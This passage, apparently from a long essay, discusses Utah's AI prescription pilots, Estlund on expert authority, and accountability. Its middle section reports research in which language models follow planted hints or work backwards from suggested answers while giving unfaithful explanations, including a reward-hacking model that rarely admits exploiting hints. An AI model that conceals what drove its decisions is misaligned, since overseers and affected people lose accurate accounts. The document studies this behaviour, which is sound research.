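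Supporters expect the systems to be about as safe as doctors and much easier to reach. If they are right, someone who judges authority by its results has little reason to keep a doctor in charge.

### Doctronic: renewing an old prescription

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test AI if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

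Suppose a woman in rural Utah has almost run out of her blood pressure tablets. She opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The system checks the details against a prescription database, then asks whether the drug is working, whether she has had side effects, and what else she takes. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It cannot change her dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances. If the case is complicated or her answers conflict, a doctor takes over. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one.

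Under the original agreement, doctors had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, then review every renewal after it was issued for the next 1,000. After that, they would check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later made the first step stricter, and each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next step. The state also removed two drugs from a list of more than 170. One was flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

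In May 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce released results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The system passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor, TechTarget reported. At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

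Doctronic's own analyses, using a published scale, rated the reported disagreements "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch. The office knew of no serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either. A doctor still had to approve each renewal throughout the five months, so the figures describe a system that was advising doctors. The agreement ran until October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it.

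### Nolla: writing a new one

Nolla's one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Patients with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app uses the answers and photographs to calculate a severity score, then chooses a treatment. Nolla's system decides more than Doctronic's because it also makes the diagnosis and doesn't require a clinician to have already chosen a treatment.

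The range of treatments is much narrower, though. Nolla's system may prescribe only medicines applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (Lofton, 2026), Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says that patients check in every week and that those who do not improve go to a clinician. Patients can also speak to a doctor by video or phone at any hour for free.

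*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The state describes stricter stages, starting with two doctors independently approving each early prescription. Before the company can apply for the next stage, the doctors and the system must agree at least 95 per cent of the time, with no mandatory exclusion missed. The final stage is a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent. If a patient suffers a severe reaction, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors approve every prescription.

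Fadul said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Such tests can show whether it picks the treatment a dermatologist would pick, but not whether patients' skin improves or how many stop using a cream because it burns.

### What Utah waived, and who pays for mistakes

Authorising a prescription without a licence is normally unlawful, but Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting its system do this within the terms of the agreement. Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

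Every prescription still goes out under the name and licence of a doctor. The state presents this as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each one, and tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the Division promises not to discipline a doctor who relied on the system, had no direct contact with the patient, and did nothing but serve as the named prescriber.

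Punishing a doctor for a renewal she never saw would be unfair and would make her one of Elish's moral crumple zones. But if she is spared, her name on the bottle means less than a patient would expect. She did not judge the case, and she cannot lose her licence merely because her name is there.

The companies carry most of the responsibility. Patients can still sue, including for malpractice, and companies must have insurance or set money aside to cover the AI's errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. Doctronic must also protect the two state bodies from any claims over its pilot. The state accepts no responsibility for what participants do, according to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

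### The case for going by results

Suppose that doctors make 40 harmful errors in every 10,000 prescriptions and an AI system makes 20. On Raz's service account, patients who would do better by following the system have the usual reason to defer to it. Insisting on a doctor means accepting 20 more harmful errors for the sake of something other than safety, such as having a person to complain to. Most parents choosing for a sick child would pick the system.

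The comparison should also include people who get no prescription. Doctronic told the state that all but five Utah counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment for three weeks may have a stroke, and a count of errors per prescription would not include that stroke.

The system should also be compared with doctors as they actually work, not with an ideal doctor. Doctronic pointed out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. When the state considered whether the system should have to see patients' existing medical records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. If a busy doctor signs 60 renewals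 at the end of the day without opening a file, replacing her with a thorough questionnaire loses very little judgement.

Many of the doctors who oppose the pilot are also arguing about results. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without a proper reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians similarly argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If they are right, the invented figure of 20 is too low, because a renewal can follow every guideline and still leave someone on the second-best drug. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", and a lower error rate would not address his point about accountability.

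The published figures do not yet settle the argument about results. Agreement with doctors is a reasonable safety check, but to make half as many errors as doctors, a system must sometimes disagree with them and be right. Doctronic has some evidence of this from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system and the clinician reached the same main diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases. Experts preferred the system's performance in 36 per cent of the remaining cases. However, diagnosing urgent problems differs from renewing prescriptions, and Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study.

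Small samples are another difficulty. At the invented rate for doctors of 40 harmful errors in 10,000 prescriptions, 250 prescriptions would produce one such error on average and would have a 37 per cent chance of producing none, so a first phase without any would show very little. Researchers would need about 12,000 prescriptions from the doctors and as many from the system to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference between 40 and 20 errors in 10,000 at the usual statistical threshold. Someone who cares about results has good reason to support a trial that collects this evidence, but cannot yet cite results to justify giving the system authority.

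### What the 20 are owed

Even if the numbers were certain, some of the 20 people the system harms might not be among the 40 whom doctors would have harmed. If doctors would have made the same mistake with 12 of the 20 and treated the other eight safely, the system would spare 28 people but leave those eight worse off, even though it reduced the total number harmed.

A supporter can reply that nobody knew in advance who the eight would be, and that everyone's risk fell from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, so each of them would have had reason to choose the system. This is a good answer only if the risk did fall for everyone. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients take unusual combinations of drugs. Doctors would harm two of them, and the system would harm 12. Among the other 9,500, doctors would harm 38 and the system would harm eight. The totals are still 40 and 20, but the 500 face six times the risk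 with the system that they would with doctors. They should have been told, or kept out of the scheme. Utah plans to study how its pilot affects particular groups of patients, but has put that off until it knows more about basic safety.

Patients harmed by a safer AI system are owed at least what a doctor would owe them: treatment for the injury, an honest account of what went wrong, and compensation where the law provides it. Compensation may be hard to get, because a patient suing for malpractice usually has to show that her care fell below professional standards, and the company would point to its system's excellent record. That record doesn't show that the system handled her case properly. But some injuries happen without any fault, and the law often leaves those patients with nothing. A fund that paid injured patients regardless of fault would be fairer, since everyone else benefits from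 the system that hurt them. The United States already has such a fund for injuries from certain vaccines.

An honest account of an error requires records. Doctronic promised to log every decision point for review, but Utah waived the company's duty as a telehealth provider to give patients their medical records, so patients must rely on other laws to get them. Someone also has to notice the error, and a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent would include only one or two of the 20 errors on average. The rest would be found only if a patient, a pharmacist or another doctor noticed them.

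People who judge by results can support all of these measures, because a company has to find this year's 20 errors to get down to 15 next year. They don't have to accept that the system itself should answer for those errors.

### Estlund: being right does not make you the boss

The political philosopher David Estlund would object to an earlier step. Peter's account of legitimacy starts from Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss, which comes from a debate about whether the wise should govern. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but denies that this gives those people the right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. On his view, authority over others needs a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept, and people can reasonably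 disagree about who the experts are. In the example, the figures of 40 and 20 would establish who prescribes better, but that prescriber's authority to decide would still need a separate justification.

The obvious reply is that a prescription doesn't order the patient to take anything, and she can leave the cream unused. Before handling her request, Doctronic's system must tell her that it is AI and get her consent, and she can see a doctor instead. Her position resembles that of two businesses that agree to let a machine settle their dispute. The reply works well for someone in Salt Lake City who has a doctor nearby but prefers to pay for an AI renewal, which Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports costs $4.

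It works less well for the woman in rural Utah. The shortage of doctors that makes the system useful to her also makes it harder for her to go elsewhere. Even so, offering her another option takes nothing away, and she can ask for one of Doctronic's own doctors. Her choice would be much less free if insurers stopped paying for doctors to renew prescriptions because a machine could do it for $4. Her choice is also not very well informed. Doctronic must tell patients how it uses their data and where to complain, but it doesn't have to tell them how often doctors disagreed with the system.

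The patient's consent is also not enough, because a prescription affects people besides the patient. It allows a pharmacist to hand over a drug that the law otherwise forbids her to supply, and the patient cannot grant that permission, any more than she could authorise her neighbour to write prescriptions. Overuse of clindamycin, an antibiotic, can also encourage resistant bacteria that spread to people who never used the app. The state legislature has to decide whose prescriptions count, so Estlund's question is better put to Utah than to the software.

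### Who holds the authority

Utah says its legislature gave it the power to run such trials. But on 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of its medical board signed a letter calling for the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two state bodies wrote that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board had not agreed its letter in a public meeting. They added that the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy kept "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets.

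Estlund's distinction counts against the doctors here. They may have been correct about renewals, and they had decades of experience, but neither gave them the authority to decide. The state might still have been wise to consult them earlier. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals, and the office's director told Lofton that board members had helped develop Nolla's pilot.

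Authority in Utah is therefore divided. The state decides whether an AI system may prescribe, what it may prescribe and when it must stop. The company designs the system and is liable for its mistakes. In the later stages, the system decides individual cases, since its prescriptions take effect without anyone's approval, although a pharmacist can hold them back. The system then has final authority in practice, but its prescriptions are valid only because the state has waived a rule and a doctor has allowed them to be issued under her name.

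Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, said Doctronic's pilot amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license". The state insists it has licensed nobody. Bressman is right that the system would be doing a licensed professional's job, but its position is far less secure than a doctor's. A doctor who might lose her licence can normally demand a hearing, whereas Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and the company has no right to take part in one.

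### When less is at stake

The state is less willing to test an AI system when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, acne cream is a good candidate for testing. A patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using it, and the weekly check-in limits how long a poor choice lasts. She has little need for a system that understands what acne means to her, as long as it reliably recognises which patients to refer. She also does not need detailed reasons for the choice of cream, because she will soon see whether it works. She still makes the main value judgement, whether clearer skin is worth some redness and peeling, each time she decides whether to keep using the cream.

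Someone still has to monitor the system as a whole. If a faulty rule led the system to prescribe a slightly worse cream to 10,000 people, each could easily reverse the decision, but few would know they had reason to. For low-stakes decisions, it is safer to omit a detailed explanation to each patient than to omit an outside body's review of the pattern of decisions.

Some renewals are much harder to undo than others, even though renewals look more routine than new prescriptions. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic's pilot excluded higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory tests. Yet the signed list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors usually check with blood tests, and apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. Renewing either of these last two for a patient who has started to bleed internally could kill him, but so could a delay,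 if he runs out and has a stroke while he waits for a doctor. Because waiting for someone accountable isn't safe either, a faster and more accurate system would save the most lives in the same cases where a mistake would give a family the strongest claim to an answer.

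## Experiments on whether language models can explain their own decisions

If a system that renewed a patient's blood thinner ran on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the patient's family could ask it why and get an answer within seconds, probably a fluent and medically sensible one. But language models learn to write explanations from the ones people write, so a model can produce a sensible explanation whatever led to the renewal.

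The family could not tell from the text alone whether the explanation was faithful. Researchers can find out more, because they control everything the model receives and can sometimes examine its internal workings.

### Planting a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether it is faithful, researchers usually take a question, add something that should not affect the answer, and see whether the answer changes. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the addition.

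Suppose a researcher asks a model which of Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Venus has the shortest day, and the model correctly picks Jupiter. She asks again in a fresh conversation, adding that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is Mars, and the model picks Mars. In its chain of thought, it writes that Mars is small and that small planets can spin quickly, so Mars is the best choice. The professor's opinion is the only thing that changed, so it very probably changed the answer, but the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning. If the model had written that the professor was probably right, its reasoning would have been faithful on this point, though its answer would still have been wrong.

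If the model still answers Jupiter, the hint had no visible effect and there is nothing to acknowledge. Researchers therefore count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. If it switches on 40 of 200 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the faithfulness rate is 25 per cent. A high rate does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful, because the test checks for only one influence.

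Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. They either suggested an answer to the model or arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models followed these cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. A model that learned in training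 to exploit hints for rewards mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Newer models and different hints

Those rates come from models that their developers have since replaced. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, most of them newer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 attempts, and the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models did not do consistently better.

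This does not show that models have become much more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate in Young's was 74.8 per cent, nearly double the earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledging them, and the provider may have updated the model between the studies. It is fairer to compare models within Young's study, where a later DeepSeek model reached 89.9 per cent.

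The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

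For these figures, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also tried a method that first searched for telltale words and passed only unclear cases to a panel of models. On the professor hints, this method gave a rate of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. The gap suggests that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present his opinion as a reason for their answer, much as an official can write "I have noted my manager's view" without admitting to following it.

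Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The August 2026 paper *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* found that whether a model acknowledges a cue also depends on where and how the model receives it. A tribunal therefore cannot use a single percentage to decide how far to trust a model's account of a particular case.

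The tribunal might also never see the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the chain of thought with the final answer in cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of these cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times and never used such words in its answers, though they appeared in 93 per cent of its chains of thought. The models only had to choose an option, which may partly explain the short answers. Still, an agency that sent people the final text and deleted the rest would often delete the only mention of what had influenced the decision.

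Experiments that plant hints may not represent real cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, partly by asking pairs of opposite questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Loire, and yes again when asked whether the Loire is longer than the Rhine, at least one of its arguments is bad. If it uses a different method each time to reach "yes", it may be fitting the argument to the answer. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

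Other researchers test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half probably didn't produce the answer. In 2026 Boppana and colleagues examined models' internal states and found that the models often reached an answer early, then kept writing as though they hadn't.

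For some tasks, the explanation can be made to produce the answer. Young cites a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short computer program, and an ordinary computer then runs it. An agency could do this with an income test, and anyone could rerun the program to check the result. But the model would still have to turn the claimant's papers into inputs for the program, and its reasons for reading a doctor's note one way rather than another would be as hard to verify as before. The method is also little help with questions that no program can express, such as how much pain a person should have to put up with.

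### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. Children learn at school to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. The model instead used two sets of steps at once. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

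When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. That method does give 95, so it justifies the answer, but the model had not used it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's account for general readers, suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

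The same research found a more worrying example. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by five, and told it that someone had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model worked backwards from that one instead. The hint test detects this behaviour from the outside, but here the researchers could see the model turn the hint into a reason. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model followed the steps it described.

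These are a few short examples, and the method captures only a fraction of what happens inside a model. Later work gives some support to the finding about arithmetic. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that language models add by combining many rules of thumb rather than following one general method. In the paper's own experiments, training improved how a small model represented numbers, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those it had trained on. The schoolbook method of carrying the 1 works for numbers of any length. These results concern how models add, not whether the newest ones still describe the schoolbook method.

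More recent research suggests that models may be able to report only some of what happens inside them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares models with people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain processes that keep them upright. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise the finding as a set of reportable internal states in the model's middle layers. If a decision depends on other states, rephrasing or repeating the question will not help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores a possible remedy by training models on descriptions of their own internal workings instead of leaving them to imitate human explanations.

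### Planting a concept

Other experiments change the activations inside the model rather than the question it is asked. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found the pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations as it prepared to answer a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average for other words. He could then add this pattern while the model was doing something else. In the main experiment, first reported in 2025, he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

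To succeed, the model had to report a thought before using the word for it, and then name the right concept. If it had used the word first, it could have noticed the word in its own output and worked backwards. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. When Lindsey planted no concept, the publicly released Claude models never reported a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and warned that models might be making up the other details they gave, such as how the thought felt.

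Experiments in 2026 have mostly used open-weight models, because outsiders cannot alter the activations of Claude or GPT. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large models. One, a Qwen model, detected a planted concept 53.9 per cent of the time at the most favourable layer, but named the right one at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it, and then guess.

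Even models' ability to notice a planted concept may be less impressive than it appears. Planting a concept made Qwen more likely to agree to strange suggestions. At one setting, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported planted thoughts more often. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some subject. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported this as a planted thought. Even when given the option of saying that the text had influenced them, they could not reliably distinguish the prompt's influence from a planted thought. Singh and colleagues think the models may be detecting anything out of the ordinary. They conclude only that this test does not show that models can introspect,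 and leave open whether they can.

Other results are more favourable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection to parts of the network that respond to the disturbance and switch off other parts that would otherwise produce a "no". Naming the concept depended largely on different parts, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account. The ability appeared only after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Disabling the mechanism that makes the model refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent.

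Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a smaller Qwen model usually denied that anyone had planted a concept, even when its activations showed that it had registered one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms. It also got better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had planted, improving from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information, where a perfect score would be about 3.2. Lederman and Mahowald question whether this is recognition, because planting a concept makes a model more likely to say the word for it, whether or not the model has noticed anything.

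The document's effect is a problem for anyone relying on a model's account of a decision, because the same model, with the same concept planted in it, gave different reports about itself depending on what it had just read. A model's statement that nothing influenced it may therefore reflect its training or instructions more than anything it has detected. Even a model that reliably detected a disturbance would still be far from explaining a decision. An officer who could tell a tribunal only that something felt odd when she refused a claim, and what it might have been about, would not have given a reason for the refusal.

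### People also give false accounts of their choices

People have similar trouble explaining their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

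This is much the same as the hint test, with position as the hint. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour as an observer would, by working out what would plausibly cause it, without special access to the real cause. The model that described carrying the 1 did something similar. Lederman and Mahowald also make this comparison, because their models appear to detect that something has happened and then make up what it was.

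In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

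Lindsey ran a comparable experiment on Claude. He inserted the word "bread" into one of its replies, where it made no sense, and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said the word was an accident, so it did better than most of the people with the photographs. But if Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in its activations before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as its own. This suggests that its answer depended on its earlier internal state and not just on the text of its reply. Someone able to alter that state could therefore make the model claim a choice it had never made.

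The people in these experiments made quick choices about things that hardly mattered to them. A judge who has spent three weeks on a case and kept notes may have a much better idea of why she reached her decision. She might still be unaware that the defendant's accent influenced her, and nobody can repeat the trial with a different accent to find out.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

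In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people expect too much of automated decisions because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Recruiters seldom explain how they compared candidates, and a doctor may be unable to say exactly what made her suspect a rare disease. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill lays out the argument's two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

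The experiments on stockings and photographs support the first premise, at least for hurried choices. The second premise is weaker. An inspector can tell one restaurant to clean up even if another is equally dirty, especially if the first serves far more customers. Likewise, a hidden prejudice in a widely used program would affect far more people than one officer's prejudice, as would tampering with Diella. A higher standard may also be easier to meet with machines. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers can observe everything inside an open language model, which nobody can do with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend holding algorithms to a higher standard in two kinds of situation.

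Another reply is that a forum does not have to rely on a person's first explanation. A tribunal can ask the benefit officer why she refused this claim and granted a similar one in March, and question her about her colleagues' evidence. Because she expects such questions, she has a reason to decide on grounds she can defend later. This can work even if she has little insight into her own mind. It is easy to ask a language model a follow-up question too, but the model may just produce another plausible text, and it is doubtful whether it would stand by its earlier answer.

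However, researchers can test a model in a way that no tribunal can test an officer. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 old claims through its model, then runs them again with the claimants' addresses removed. If 60 decisions change and none of the model's written reasons mentioned an address, the agency has evidence of an unstated influence that cross-examining an officer might never have uncovered. The agency does not need to believe the model's reasons to run this test, but it does have to think of removing the addresses, repeat the runs to rule out random variation, and keep the version of the model that made the original decisions. The uncertainty over whether DeepSeek-R1 had changed between the two studies shows how easily that last condition can fail.

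Some philosophers reply that the real causes of a decision matter less than whether the decider can justify it in public. An appeal court generally examines a judge's written reasons and does not try to reconstruct what she was thinking. It can overturn the judgment if the reasons are bad, and later courts can hold judges to good ones. Similarly, Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that opening an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny is not the best way to achieve fairness, trust or the ability to contest decisions.

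This reply defends judges against the charge of opacity but does not obviously justify asking more of machines. If a judge need only give good reasons in public, a language model that writes equally good reasons seems to meet the same standard. Zerilli and colleagues could accept the reply and still conclude that judges and models should face the same test. To justify a stricter test for models, a critic would have to add that a judge commits herself to her reasons and a model does not, which is a point about ownership, not transparency.

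The real causes of a decision also matter more when a good justification could support more than one answer. The sum of 36 and 59 can only be 95, so a sound argument for that answer is enough, however the model reached it. In the hiring example, a model could write a convincing case for applicant A, who did better on the test, or for applicant B, who had more experience. If B's surname decided the matter, the letter about A's test score would still be accurate and reasonable, and B would have no reason to suspect anything. European law already requires credit agencies to describe the procedure they actually applied. An employer could not give B the same assurance by asking the model for its reasons, but it could run her application again under A's surname.

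## Whether a current AI system can own a decision and answer for it

Arguments for keeping machines out of decisions are much older than language models. One of the best known is a line from a 1979 IBM training manual, which Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, quotes on IBM's own website: a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". With its unstated step added, the argument is:

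1. A computer cannot be held accountable.
2. Only a decider who can be held accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore, a computer may not make a management decision.

A decider may not have to be answerable to anyone to have the final say. English law has protected jurors from punishment for their verdicts since 1670. Jurors normally give no reasons, and the prosecution can hardly ever appeal against an acquittal. Yet few people conclude that juries should not decide criminal cases. Jurors do reach their own judgement after hearing the evidence. If that helps to justify their authority, a decider who answers to nobody may still have a claim to decide, provided the decision is the decider's own.

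The second premise is easier to accept if it means only that somebody must be accountable for each decision, but then it no longer rules out computers. In Utah, for example, companies have accepted liability for what their prescribing systems do. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud quotes, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". In April 2024 a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist while its driver was looking at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but Bonderud points out that one could also blame Tesla, the people who wrote the software or the road safety regulator.

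The argument therefore depends on whether the computer can own a decision and whether the computer, or someone on its behalf, can answer for that decision.

### Signs that a judgement is one's own

No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense, according to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026). Philosophers who follow Kant call someone autonomous if she lives by principles she has thought about and endorsed. Engineers use the word for a system that runs without instructions at every step, which can make software sound as though it already owns its decisions. The paper also warns that companies can use the word to explain failures away. If software deletes a database "autonomously", people may stop asking who gave it permission to delete anything.

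They are right to separate the two meanings, but they assert the claim about current systems without testing it. Nobody can observe endorsement directly, in a person or a machine, but it usually has signs. Someone who endorses a principle applies it when the same question is worded differently, gives it up in response to a good argument but not just because somebody disapproves, and extends it to new cases.

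### Steady answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that tested the same skill but differed in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86 per cent.

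If each answer had an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions on which its answers varied. The varying answers count more against a model owning its decisions, because an officer who refuses a claim on Monday but would have granted it on Tuesday hardly has a settled view of it.

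This is only indirect evidence about judgement, because the questions had correct answers and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent. People got 91 per cent of the original questions right, but nobody asked them the same question several times. A claimant would worry more about the 8 per cent of wrong answers in which the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail that the researchers had changed. If a claimant's case looks ordinary apart from one decisive fact, the decider needs to notice that fact.

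Models can be steadier than people on questions about values. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, found that people gave consistent answers to reworded questions about values about 85 per cent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 per cent of the time, and the other eight did so every time. But Scout was also more likely than people to agree with opposing statements about personality, as if someone described herself as both outgoing and shy. Steadiness is also not enough for ownership, because a system can answer consistently without having a view.

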